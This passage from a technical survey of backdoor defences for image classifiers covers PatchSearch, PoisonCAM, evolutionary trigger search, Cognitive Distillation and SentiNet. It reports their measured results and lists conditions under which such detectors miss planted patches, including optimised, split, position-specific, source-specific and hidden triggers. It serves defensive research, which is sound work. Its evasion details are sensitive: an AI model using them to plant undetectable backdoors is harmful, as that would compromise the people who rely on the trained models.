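| Accuracy on triggered images, no filtering | 35.3% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy on triggered images after filtering | 61.5% | 64.5% | 63.7% |
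| Accuracy on triggered images, network trained on clean data | 60.6% | 64.6% | 64.7% |

PatchSearch finds nearly all the poisoned images and removes almost all of the backdoor. About half the images it deletes are clean, but these clean images make up less than 1% of the dataset. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

At the 1% rate, the attacker stamped every picture of the target class, so removing the poison also removes nearly all of that class. This probably explains why the network wrongly chose the target class more often after filtering. On ordinary images from other classes, these errors rose from about 15 in 4,950 to 43. A defender who can identify the class might therefore want to replace its pictures.

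Tejankar and colleagues also compared PatchSearch with an earlier defence that trains a new network on trusted images to imitate the backdoored one. When a quarter of the data was trusted, that defence had 44.6% accuracy on ordinary images and an attack success rate of about 0.8%. PatchSearch had 49.4% accuracy and a 1.0% attack success rate without using any trusted images.

### Choosing the throwaway network

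PatchSearch works better if the network it examines has learned the backdoor well. With ResNet-18 and an older training method, MoCo-v2, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time. About half of the top 20 images were poisoned, whereas 99.5% were with BYOL. Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched the data with a ViT-B network, in which the backdoor was stronger, and trained the final ResNet-18 on the cleaned images. The attack success rate fell to 0.8%. Weakly learned triggers caused a similar problem in the tests of Spectral Signatures, and training a more vulnerable throwaway network might help there too.

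For the same reason, the defender should not protect the throwaway network. A training technique called i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one image onto another, makes networks rely less on any single region. It reduced the attack success rate of the ViT-B network from 34.5% to 4.9% without removing any poisoned images, but using it on the throwaway network would make triggers harder to find. Tejankar and colleagues apply it only to the final network, where combining it with PatchSearch lowers the rate to 0.4%.

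The defender also has to choose the size of the square without knowing the size of the trigger. If the size is wrong, most images get similar scores. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest relative standard deviation,

standard deviation of the poison scores / average poison score.

In the paper's tests, this rule always picked the size with the most poisoned images in the top 20. With this rule, PatchSearch also reduced the attack success rate from 32% to below 1% for triggers of 75 by 75 pixels, and from about 50% to below 1% for triggers of 100 by 100 pixels.

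Like Spectral Signatures, PatchSearch deletes images even from an unpoisoned dataset. In one test it removed about 6,000 images, several times as many as it usually removed from a poisoned dataset, though accuracy fell only slightly. The poison classifier learns whatever the top 20 squares contain, so if they contain ordinary details, it flags ordinary images that resemble them. A defender could check for an attack by looking at the 20 squares, which should repeatedly show the same pattern if the dataset is poisoned.

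### A less favourable re-test

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) re-tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% poison and rottweilers as the target class. Only 10% of PatchSearch's 20 top-ranked squares contained the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues had reported 96.5% and 99.5% at that poisoning rate, depending on the network. The choice of throwaway network may explain part of the gap, since it strongly affected their own results.

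Filtering still reduced the attack success rate from 63.9% to 0.4%, but the poison classifier's precision was only 5.4%. If it caught nearly all of the roughly 650 poisoned images, it must have deleted about 12,000 images in total, almost a tenth of the dataset.

Qian and colleagues' own method, PoisonCAM, keeps the clusters, the pasting test and the poison classifier, but replaces Grad-CAM. It covers randomly placed squares of the image and checks whether this moves the image to another cluster, or at least away from the centre of its own. The area where covering has the greatest effect becomes the candidate trigger. PoisonCAM located the trigger in 95% of the top 20 squares and raised the classifier's precision to 49.3%.

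| Average over ten target classes, 0.5% poison | No filtering | PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 38.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy on images without the trigger | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

Two target classes account for most of the attack success that remains after PatchSearch. The attack success rate was 24.5% for laptops and 15.1% for pirate ships, compared with at most 3.5% for each of the other classes. PatchSearch can fail more broadly against newer attacks. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that PatchSearch found only about half of that attack's poisoned images.

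### Searching for the trigger by evolution

A heat map needs a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits every trigger. If it is too high, the region contains only part of the trigger, and if it is too low, it includes much of the ordinary picture. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Grad-CAM only to narrow the search. The method draws a rectangle around the cells that score above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, enlarges it a little and looks for the trigger mainly inside it.

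The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Here, each candidate is a rectangle described by four numbers, two for its upper-left corner and two for its height and width. The algorithm starts with 40 random rectangles. To modify a rectangle u, it picks two others at random and computes

v = u + 0.3 × (u₁ − u₂).

It then makes a new rectangle by taking each of the four numbers from either u or v, with equal probability. The new rectangle replaces u if its fitness is higher. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and ends sooner if the best fitness stops improving.

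The fitness of a rectangle is

1000 × flag + 1000 × flips − s²/S.

The flag is 1 if filling the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the network's prediction, and 0 otherwise. The flips term is the share of ten clean images that the network assigns to the suspect image's class after the rectangle is pasted onto them. The last term favours small rectangles; s is the rectangle's area and S is the whole image's area.

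For example, a 160-by-160 image has an area of 25,600 pixels. A 40-by-40 rectangle that just covers the trigger, changes the answer when filled in, and converts all ten clean images has a fitness of 2,000 − 100, or 1,900. An 80-by-80 rectangle with the same effects has a fitness of 400, because its area is four times as large and the penalty grows with the square of the area. The penalty is much weaker in small images. In a 32-by-32 image, a rectangle covering half the picture loses only 256 points.

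When the search finishes, the detector pastes the best rectangle onto clean images once more. If more than half of their predictions change to the suspect image's class, it treats the suspect image as poisoned. SentiNet uses the pasting test only after Grad-CAM has chosen the region, whereas this method uses it throughout the search to adjust the region's position and size.

Like SentiNet, it checks images at run time, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with two other defences that do the same. Februus removes the most important Grad-CAM region from every image and repaints the gap, while NEO tries random blocks and tests them by pasting. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images.

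| Defence | Road signs, 2-by-2 yellow block | Faces, trigger designed for the network | Faces, British flag at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% / 100.0% | 100% / 95.5% | 99.4% / 93.3% |
| Februus | 0.5% / 77.0% | 92.8% / 89.6% | 3.5% / 75.6% |
| NEO | 12.9% / 73.7% | 14.0% / 81.7% | 7.2% / 72.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 0% / 100.0% | 0% / 94.8% | 0.7% / 93.1% |

The evolutionary search stopped nearly every attack with little loss of accuracy. It also stopped every attack with two or three copies of the flag in one image, and all but 0.4% of those with flags of random size. With a population of ten rectangles instead of 40, the attack on road signs still succeeded 15.5% of the time.

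The search requires a lot of computation, however. The network must classify 11 images for each new rectangle, so 40 rectangles over 100 rounds could take 44,000 classifications for a single suspect image. In one example Zhou and colleagues plot, the search finished after 11 rounds, or about 5,000 classifications. A defender could hardly run this on every image in a large training set, but could use it on a short list from a detector that needs less computation. The defender can also use the extracted trigger to repair the network. Zhou and colleagues pasted extracted triggers onto two correctly labelled images per class and briefly retrained the networks, which reduced the attack success rate to zero in all three tests.

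### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved away from Grad-CAM. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) filters training data for models that handle images and text. Its tests used a black square at the centre of the image, the same square at random positions and a checkerboard patch, each on 10% of the training images. It reports high recall even on the more difficult patterns, and shows how the model's attention responds to the poisoned images.

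*BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks images given to pretrained vision encoders, networks that produce feature vectors for other systems to use. It covers more and more of an image and tracks how its feature vector changes. If the image contains a trigger patch, the vector barely changes while the patch is intact, then changes sharply once enough of the patch is covered.

TRIM, the run-time detector in *Beyond Small Patches*, needs no clean images. It divides the image into segments with a general-purpose segmentation model and excludes large segments, which probably show the main object or the background. It then fills in the remaining segments one at a time with plausible content. If the classifier's prediction changes, TRIM treats the segment as a possible trigger. Finally, it fills in all of these possible triggers together and classifies the repaired image.

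TRIM tests whether a region is necessary for the prediction, but not whether the region can produce that prediction in other images, because it doesn't paste the segment onto them. A small but important part of an ordinary object could therefore look like a trigger. To save time, TRIM stores the features of segments it has already classified and reuses the result when a very similar segment appears. The lowest attack success rate the paper reports is 1.16%, and the highest accuracy on clean images is 87.87%.

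## Cognitive Distillation: measuring how little of an image the model needs

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced Cognitive Distillation in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. The method removes as much of an image as it can without changing the network's output, then measures how much is left. If a few pixels are enough to preserve the output, the image is suspect. Cognitive Distillation works within a single image, whereas SentiNet and PatchSearch use Grad-CAM to find an important region and test it on other images.

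Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output, whereas an older technique, meaningful perturbation, finds what to delete so that the network no longer recognizes, say, a cat. Cognitive Distillation also needs no label, because it compares the network's output on the reduced image with its output on the original.

### Learning the mask

For each image x, the method learns a mask m, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with a random colour δ. The masked image is

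x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · δ,

and the method looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m).

Here f is the network's output, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, so ‖m‖₁ is the total of the mask. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring mask values differ. For f, CD-L uses the network's class scores before they are converted into probabilities, and CD-F uses the feature vector from the last convolutional layer.

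Without the first term, the best mask would be empty, and without the second, the method could keep the whole picture, since that leaves the output unchanged. The third term discourages scattered pixels, so the mask is more likely to outline a recognisable shape. This helps a person viewing the mask more than it helps the detector. Huang and colleagues varied β from 1 to 100 with little effect on detection.

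The method fills removed areas with a new random colour at every step. If it always used black, removing a black pixel would change nothing, and the mask would drop that pixel even if the network relied on it. When Huang and colleagues tried black on BadNets images, the mask kept only the white pixels of the trigger. A fixed grey would cause the same problem for grey pixels.

### A patch and an animal's head

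Suppose a 32-by-32 picture shows a cat whose head fills a 14-by-14 square. An attacker takes one copy, stamps a 3-by-3 patch in its corner and labels the copy "truck". The other copy has no patch and keeps the label "cat". The table compares a few possible masks for each copy, with α set to 0.01, the value Huang and colleagues used for CD-L on CIFAR-10. The output changes are made up, and the table omits the smoothness term.

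| Image | Part kept | Pixels kept | Output change | Output change + 0.01 × pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Whole picture | 1,024 | 0 | 10.24 |
| Poisoned | Head and patch | 205 | 0.1 | 2.15 |
| Poisoned | Patch | 9 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Clean | Whole picture | 1,024 | 0 | 10.24 |
| Clean | Head | 196 | 0.5 | 2.46 |
| Clean | 3-by-3 piece of an ear | 9 | 12 | 12.09 |

The best mask for the poisoned copy keeps nine pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, while the best mask for the clean copy keeps 196, or 19%. The patch is enough because the network has learned to classify any picture containing it as a truck. In the clean copy, the network needs much more of the cat, because a small piece of an ear could belong to many animals.

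CD-L compares the scores of all ten classes, so the patch has to reproduce all of them, not just the highest. If the cat in the poisoned copy still noticeably raised the "cat" score, the mask would have to keep part of the cat too.

If α is too large or too small, the two copies get masks of the same size. At 0.1, the total loss would be 12.9 for the piece of ear and 20.1 for the head, so the clean copy would also get a nine-pixel mask. At 0.0001, both copies would keep the whole picture. Huang and colleagues found detection stable for values between 0.005 and 0.05. They suggest first extracting masks for a few images and checking that the masks cover the main object.

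### Large triggers can also give small masks

On CIFAR-10, the masks for BadNets and two other attacks with small or scattered triggers highlighted the triggers. Huang and colleagues also examined eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, such as faint blends and warps. The masks for these attacks were also suspiciously small and shifted away from the main object.

To test whether the part of a trigger marked by the mask was enough for an attack, the researchers kept only that part and restored the original pixels everywhere else. They then poisoned the training data with these reduced triggers and tested the networks with the full ones. The eight triggers shrank to about 40% of the image, and the attacks worked about as well as before.

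Forty percent is still a large area, but the cut-off counted every pixel with a mask value above 0.05, and many of those values were probably low. A "small" mask is therefore one whose values add up to a low total, and it can be spread across the image.

### Setting the threshold

The detector flags an image if ‖m‖₁ is at or below a threshold t. For cleaning a training set, Huang and colleagues leave the exact threshold to the defender and suggest flagging images whose masks are much smaller than the mean or median. For checking new images, they use clean reference images to set

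t = μ − γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean mask totals, and γ controls how strict the test is. In the experiments, γ was 1 and the reference set was 1% of the clean training data.

If mask totals followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 16% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged between 11% and 17% of them for ten of the eleven attacks, and between 33% and 37% for the other. Against BadNets with a ResNet-18, the detector caught every poisoned test image and flagged 14.5% of the clean ones. At those rates, a 50,000-image training set with 5% poison would yield about 6,900 false alarms, and precision would be 27%. With 1% poison, precision would be about 6.5%.

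Most of these false alarms come from the threshold. Ranking the images by their ResNet-18 masks separated the poisoned ones almost perfectly, so a stricter threshold could have removed nearly all the false alarms without missing many poisoned images. A defender could plot the mask totals and look for a separate group at the low end, though there may not be a clear gap.

### Detection scores

The main tests covered twelve attacks, each poisoning 5% of the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues ran eleven of them on CIFAR-10, BadNets again on GTSRB, and two attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They trained several network designs on each dataset and didn't use data augmentation, because it might have weakened the attacks.

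Over all these tests, CD-L averaged an AUROC of 0.965 on the training images and CD-F averaged 0.927. The best of the five other detectors averaged 0.846. The next table shows only the attacks that include a patch. STRIP, one of the other detectors, blends each image with others and flags it if the network's prediction stays steady.

| Data and attack | CD-L | CD-F | STRIP | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
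|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.940 | 0.889 | 0.979 | 0.776 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark patch | 0.969 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.696 | 0.592 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label patch with added noise | 0.988 | 0.935 | 0.973 | 0.701 | 0.408 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.573 | 0.982 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.997 |

The comparison is hard on Spectral Signatures, because Huang and colleagues did not supply the target class.

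CD-L's weakest result in the table is for the plain BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where STRIP has the higher AUROC. Results vary widely between the networks included in the average. The next table adds the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all true positive rates. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on it.

| Network (BadNets, CIFAR-10) | CD-L: AUROC | CD-L: precision-recall | STRIP: AUROC | STRIP: precision-recall |
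|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.371 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.644 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.623 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.963 | 0.678 | 0.991 | 0.756 |
| PreActResNet-101 | 0.741 | 0.128 | 0.987 | 0.647 |

On three of the five networks, CD-L separates poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly and has far better precision than STRIP. On PreActResNet-101, it ranks many clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. That network had certainly learned the backdoor, because the attack succeeded on every triggered test image. The ranking may have been poor because Huang and colleagues used the same α for every network. If a network's class scores are unusually large, small changes in the picture produce large output changes, and the mask has to keep more of the picture. The defender chooses the throwaway network, so ResNet-18 or VGG-16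 would be safer on this evidence.

The method measures each image separately, so unlike clustering, it does not need the poisoned images to form a group of a certain size. The poisoning rate should therefore matter little once the network has learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues varied the rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10% of the dataset and found that detection remained good. At rates above 5%, detection dropped slightly for four attacks, none of which uses a patch. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the rate.

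Ranking images by mask size can also be useful without a threshold. In another test, Huang and colleagues treated the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks as poisoned and the 70% with the largest as clean. They trained the backdoored network for five more passes, raising its error on the first set and lowering it on the second. On average over eleven attacks, selecting the images with CD-L led to a lower attack success rate than selecting them by training loss, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does.

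### Computing cost

Learning a mask takes 100 steps, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards once. Learning masks for a whole dataset therefore takes about as much computation as 100 passes of training. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 60 passes and their ImageNet networks for 200, so learning the masks takes somewhat more computation than training for CIFAR-10 and about half as much for ImageNet. Clustering takes much less, because it needs each feature vector only once. But learning masks is practical for a whole training set, unlike the evolutionary search for triggers.

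### How the method has fared since

In the later CLIP study by the same first author, Huang and colleagues found Cognitive Distillation and other existing detectors less accurate than density scores.

The method assumes that a network learns a trigger more easily than ordinary features. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that this assumption can fail when the attacker's label depends on the object as well as the patch.

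Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *PSBD* that detectors of poisoned training images often either miss many of them or flag too many clean ones. The false positive rates above fit the second description. Their own detector also seems to flag too many clean images, judging by its false alarms in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

### Small masks in unpoisoned face data

A network can need very little of an image without any attack. Huang and colleagues showed this with CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair or heavy makeup. They added no triggers. They trained a classifier for each attribute and selected the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for that classifier. They then checked which other attributes were unusually common among the selected images, using the score

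s = (share among selected images − share among all images) / (the larger of the share among all images and 1 minus that share).

For example, if 15% of all the faces had blond hair and 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be (0.90 − 0.15)/0.85, or 0.88. For rare attributes, the score can rise much further above zero than it can fall below it. In this example, it would be only −0.18 if none of the selected faces had blond hair.

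Biases in a dataset are shortcuts, just as triggers are. For the gender classifier, the two attributes with the highest scores were blond hair and heavy makeup, both of which earlier research had identified as biases in CelebA. The method also linked makeup with arched eyebrows, and being male with several kinds of beard.

A small mask therefore shows that the network relied on little of the image, but not whether someone planted the detail it relied on. Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even in an unpoisoned dataset, because they may reveal a bias. Deleting these images automatically could make the bias harder to study and remove images of some kinds of people more than others. As with PatchSearch's top squares, looking at the masks would often help identify a planted patch, since it stays the same across faces while hair and makeup vary.

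## When detectors that look at important regions miss a patch

SentiNet, PatchSearch and Cognitive Distillation all start from the part of an image that the network relies on. SentiNet and PatchSearch then paste that part onto other images. This works only if the trigger is compact, the network relies on it, and it works on other images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes patch detectors as targeting triggers that are compact and usually reusable. Many triggers lack one of these properties.

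### Important to the model or to a viewer

Most people would say the dog is the important part of a dog photograph. An object detector, a network that draws boxes around the things in a picture, would also pick out the dog. But a backdoored classifier may base its prediction on a patch in the corner.

If a defender crops every training image to its main object before testing it, the crop can remove the patch. For example, if a dog is in the middle and the patch is in the corner, every later test runs on an ordinary picture of a dog, and even a good test can't detect the patch. A network trained on the uncropped pictures will still learn the backdoor. Training on the cropped pictures would avoid this, but only for patches outside the object. In SentiNet's road-sign test, Chou and colleagues cropped the pictures to the stop signs, and the yellow flower remained because it was on the sign, just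 below the word "stop".

A saliency map can still highlight a corner patch, because the map depends on the network's prediction. The Grad-CAM maps in *Beyond Small Patches* highlight the fish or the traffic sign in clean pictures and the area around the patch in triggered ones. After TRIM fills in the patch, the maps highlight the object again. These maps are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

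The saliency map also has to come from a network that responds to the trigger. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses pretrained networks without retraining them and puts the backdoor in a visual prompt. This prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, here a border 30 pixels wide, that a user adds to every image so that the network can do a new task. With the backdoored border, Grad-CAM maps for pictures of a ship and a dog concentrated on a small corner patch, but with a clean border, the maps changed little when the patch was added. A defender who computes saliency maps with a clean network from elsewhere will therefore mostly see the regions a person would notice.

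### The failure conditions

Even with the right network, a region-based detector can miss a patch under seven conditions. Researchers have measured only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The map is too coarse | Misses measured, cause argued |
| The network has learned the backdoor weakly | Measured |
| The object supports the same label as the patch | Argued, with some results against it |
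| The trigger is split into parts | Argued |
| The trigger works in only one place | Argued |
| The trigger works on only one source class | Measured |
| The patch is absent from the training images | Attack measured, failure of these detectors argued |

### A map with large cells

A ResNet usually reduces a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 grid in its last convolutional layer. Each cell of the Grad-CAM map then corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A 5-by-5 patch fills 2.4% of that block.

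The patch's 25 pixels can still produce a strong response in their cell if training has made the network sensitive to them, because the network's layers respond to patterns and don't simply average the pixels in a block. Each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is also much larger than its own block. Neighbouring cells' receptive fields overlap, so one patch may activate several cells. The map therefore shows roughly where the trigger is, but not its outline.

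The pasting test can still work with a rough outline. If only one cell is hot, the cut-out contains the whole patch and 999 other pixels, and covers 2% of the picture. It should still change other images' predictions. But if the heat spreads over three by three cells, the cut-out measures 96 by 96 pixels and covers 18% of the picture. Pasted onto a clean image, it may hide the object, in which case the random noise that SentiNet uses for comparison will hide it too. The trigger then becomes harder to distinguish from a large ordinary object. A stricter cut-off can make the cut-out too small, because if the patch lies across two cells and only one of them passes, part of the trigger is left out.

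SentiNet's measured true positive rate was lower on road signs than on faces, which Chou and colleagues attribute to the road-sign network's coarser map. But the two networks also differed in their task, their trigger and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

A defender can use the map just to narrow a finer search, as Zhou and colleagues do, or instead learn a mask with a value for every pixel, as in Cognitive Distillation. *BackdoorIDS* gradually covers the image and exposes a trigger once almost half of the trigger is covered, so it doesn't need to locate the patch.

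### Plain and optimised triggers

Huang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often SentiNet misses triggered images on four networks, using CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The plain trigger was a 2-by-2 black-and-white patch in the bottom-right corner. The optimised trigger was a 4-by-4 patch in the centre, whose pattern the attacker had adjusted during training to strengthen the attack. The table also includes STRIP, which blends whole images and needs no saliency map.

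| Network | Plain trigger: missed by SentiNet | Optimised trigger: attack success rate | Optimised trigger: missed by SentiNet | Optimised trigger: missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 96.4% | 63.8% | 5.0% |
| ResNeXt trained on Instagram photos | 1.0% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 7.8% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3.3% |

SentiNet did well on the plain trigger except with CLIP, where it missed about a third of the triggered images. Whenever it missed a plain trigger, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the patch accurately. With the optimised trigger, SentiNet missed most of the triggered images on three of the four networks, and nearly all of them on CLIP. Its false positive rate was between 6% and 13% throughout.

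The STRIP column helps explain the misses. On the last three networks, STRIP caught at least 92% of the images with the optimised trigger, so the trigger still determined the prediction when the rest of the picture changed. SentiNet's pasting test should have worked on such a trigger, but it evidently failed because Grad-CAM selected the wrong region to paste.

SentiNet missed the optimised trigger far more often than the plain one. Large map cells are a poor explanation for this, because the optimised trigger would fill more of its cell. After the pictures are enlarged, the optimised trigger measures 28 by 28 pixels and the plain one 14 by 14. In a 7-by-7 map, the optimised trigger would fit entirely inside the central cell and fill 77% of it, while the plain one would fill 19% of a corner cell.

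The central position may matter more, since a patch there lies on or near the object and may be hard to tell apart from it on the map. The optimised pattern may also play a part. Huang, Zhao and colleagues changed the size, position and pattern together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They also tested images at run time, with the backdoor in the border and not in the network's weights, so the exact rates may not apply to searching a training set. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examines how attackers can also design triggers to mislead saliency maps.

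### A backdoor that the network has learned weakly

If the network hardly uses the patch, changing the patch hardly changes the class score, so Grad-CAM gives it little weight. The pasting test also works poorly, because the patch changes few predictions even when the detector cuts it out perfectly.

PatchSearch gives the clearest measurement: far fewer of its top-ranked images were poisoned when the network had learned the backdoor weakly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliberately weaken a trigger to evade both SentiNet and STRIP, citing the ResNet-50 result, where the attack still worked 61.6% of the time.

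That result supports the suggestion for STRIP, which missed 87.2% of the triggered images, but it is less convincing for SentiNet. SentiNet missed 37.1% on ResNet-50, a smaller share than on the three networks where the attack was stronger. That figure is also close to the 38.4% of triggered images that didn't fool the network. If the test included those images, many of the misses may have been harmless.

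If a detector misses a patch in a training set because its throwaway network learned the trigger weakly, the miss can still matter, since the final network may learn the trigger better. Searching with a network that is more vulnerable to the backdoor worked for PatchSearch.

### An object that supports the same label

In a dirty-label image, the object and the patch are evidence for different classes, so a Grad-CAM map for the target class should highlight the patch. In a clean-label image, such as a real speed-limit sign with a sticker, both the object and the patch raise the target class's score, so the map may not single out the patch.

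Suppose the highest value on the map is 10, on part of the sign, and the patch has a value of 4. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the maximum, or 1.5, so its cut-out contains both. This large cut-out resembles an ordinary object when SentiNet pastes it. PatchSearch cuts out the square with the highest values, so it takes part of the sign and may miss the patch.

SentiNet usually narrows the region by subtracting only the heat maps of classes other than the predicted one. This is unlikely to help with a clean-label image, because the object belongs to the predicted class and would probably stay in the region.

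This argument is reasonable, but detectors have done well on some poisoned images where the patch is on a picture of the target class. PatchSearch found nearly all the poisoned images of this kind in its main tests. On CIFAR-10, Cognitive Distillation did better on a clean-label patch attack than on BadNets, probably because the noise the attacker added made the network rely more on the patch. PatchSearch has a different advantage, because its poison classifier needs only a few images in which the patch stands out.

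*BackdoorIDS* claims that a network gives almost no attention to ordinary features while a trigger is present. If so, detectors that look at important regions would not miss the patch. But the paper studies backdoors in pretrained encoders, and its claim may not hold for a classifier that learns from clean-label images, because that classifier can use the object as well as the patch.

### A trigger in several parts

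An image with two patches can contain two complete triggers or two halves of one. If each patch is a complete trigger, filling in one leaves the backdoor active because the other remains, and pasting either into another image activates the backdoor there. If the patches are halves that only work together, filling in one deactivates the backdoor, and pasting only one into another image has no effect.

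| Two patches in one image | Fill in one of them | Paste one of them onto a clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for the target class | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
| The network needs both | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |

Pasting a single piece of a trigger fails when the trigger works only with both halves present. PatchSearch cuts out one 60-by-60 square, so it can't capture two halves that are too far apart to fit inside it. SentiNet can, because its mask may consist of separate regions. Chou and colleagues put two adversarial patches in the same image and found that the mask covered substantial portions of both 97.4% of the time. But each patch could fool the network alone, so the test doesn't show what happens when a trigger works only as a whole.

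Filling in one region at a time can fail when an image contains two complete triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* tested images with several triggers, and TRIM removed only the first one it detected. That was consistently a BadNets patch, presumably because it influenced the network most, and the others stayed in the image. In a photograph of a tench (a fish), one patch changed the network's answer to "cassette player" and another could change it to "gas pump", so removing only one may not restore the right answer.

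A defender could use both tests and repeat the filling until the prediction stops changing. Screening a training set requires less than screening inputs at run time, because the defender can delete an image after finding one trigger in it.

### A trigger that works in only one place

If every poisoned image has the patch in the bottom-right corner, the network may learn to respond to it only there. A detector that cuts out the patch and pastes it in the middle of another picture could then measure no effect and mark the poisoned image as clean.

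*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) remedies this by copying part of the suspect image and pasting it at exactly the same location in clean images. In its example, the trigger is a single black pixel in the lower-right corner of an image of a digit. If the copied area contains the pixel, the model should give all the pasted images the attacker's label. The method combines five measurements of this kind and trains a classifier to decide whether the image contains a trigger.

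A detector loses little by keeping the cut-out in its original position, because a trigger that works anywhere also works there. SentiNet's mask already preserves the position. The defender could also shift the images at random while training the throwaway network, so that the patch appears in more places, but this might weaken the backdoor and make it harder to find. The black-pixel example illustrates the idea but doesn't compare positions, so it is unclear how many triggers a detector would miss by moving the cut-out.

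### A trigger that works on only one source class

The pasting test also depends on which images the detector pastes onto. Tang and colleagues used the 43 classes of GTSRB to measure how this changes with the attacker's choice of images to poison. Only the attack in the last row uses cover images to make the trigger source-specific.

| Poisoned images | Cover images | Triggered images that the network assigns to the target class |
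|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from ten classes | None | 95.8% of all classes |
| 2,000 from one class | None | 67.1% of all classes |
| 200 from one class | None | 54.6% of all classes |
| 2% of the dataset, from one class | 1% of the dataset | 98.0% of the source class, 4.7% of the others |

Without cover images, pasting the trigger onto test pictures would still change the predictions for more than half of them, far more than a small ordinary detail should. Cover images would reduce that to very few. If a detector pastes the trigger onto 100 clean images spread evenly over the 43 classes, only two or three of them belong to the source class. About seven predictions would change in total, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary detail.

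Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger instead of relying on Grad-CAM to find it. When they plotted SentiNet's two measurements, the triggered images still lay among the clean ones, with high confidence under noise but few changed predictions, so a better saliency map would not have helped.

A defender could count the changed predictions separately for each class. At the rates above, a source-specific trigger would change the predictions for about 98 of 100 pictures from its source class. On GTSRB, this takes 4,300 classifications for each suspect region and requires enough clean pictures of every class. Tang and colleagues tried something similar with STRIP, giving it clean images from the source class only. STRIP improved, but at a true positive rate of 95% it still flagged 54.2% of the clean images. They attribute this to the blending, which damages the features of the source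 class. Pasting a small region does much less damage, so the pasting test would probably do better. SCAn avoids the pasting test by comparing feature vectors across classes.

### A patch that is absent from the training images

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack whose poisoned images contain no patch. The patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. To make the poisoned images, the attacker alters pictures of the target class so slightly that they still look normal and match their labels. In a particular pretrained network, each altered picture has a feature vector close to that of a source-class picture with the patch. When a developer adapts that network to a new task using these pictures, the network learns to assign that region of feature space to the target class.

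In the main tests, Saha and colleagues trained the last layer of AlexNet to distinguish two ImageNet classes, with 800 clean pictures of each. They added 100 poisoned pictures to the target class, or 11% of the enlarged class. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel patch, covering 1.8% of the picture and placed at random. The network classified 98.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 43.7% of source-class pictures with the patch. An attack with visible patches and wrong labels had a similar effect, reducing accuracy on patched source-class pictures to 42.4%.

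These images contain no patch for a region-based detector to find. Any region it cuts out contains part of a normal-looking picture with faint changes, which should have little effect when pasted onto other images. Looking at the cut-outs wouldn't help a person either. This follows from how the attack works, but Saha and colleagues didn't test a region-based detector.

In a test of Spectral Signatures, the detector was given the target class and removed 135 of its 900 pictures. For eight of the ten pairs of classes, it removed none of the 100 poisoned pictures. For the other two, it removed 55 and 8. Removing 135 pictures at random would catch 15 on average. One reason may be that the layers that produced the feature vectors were frozen, so training on the poisoned pictures could not amplify their signal as it does when a whole network learns a visible trigger.

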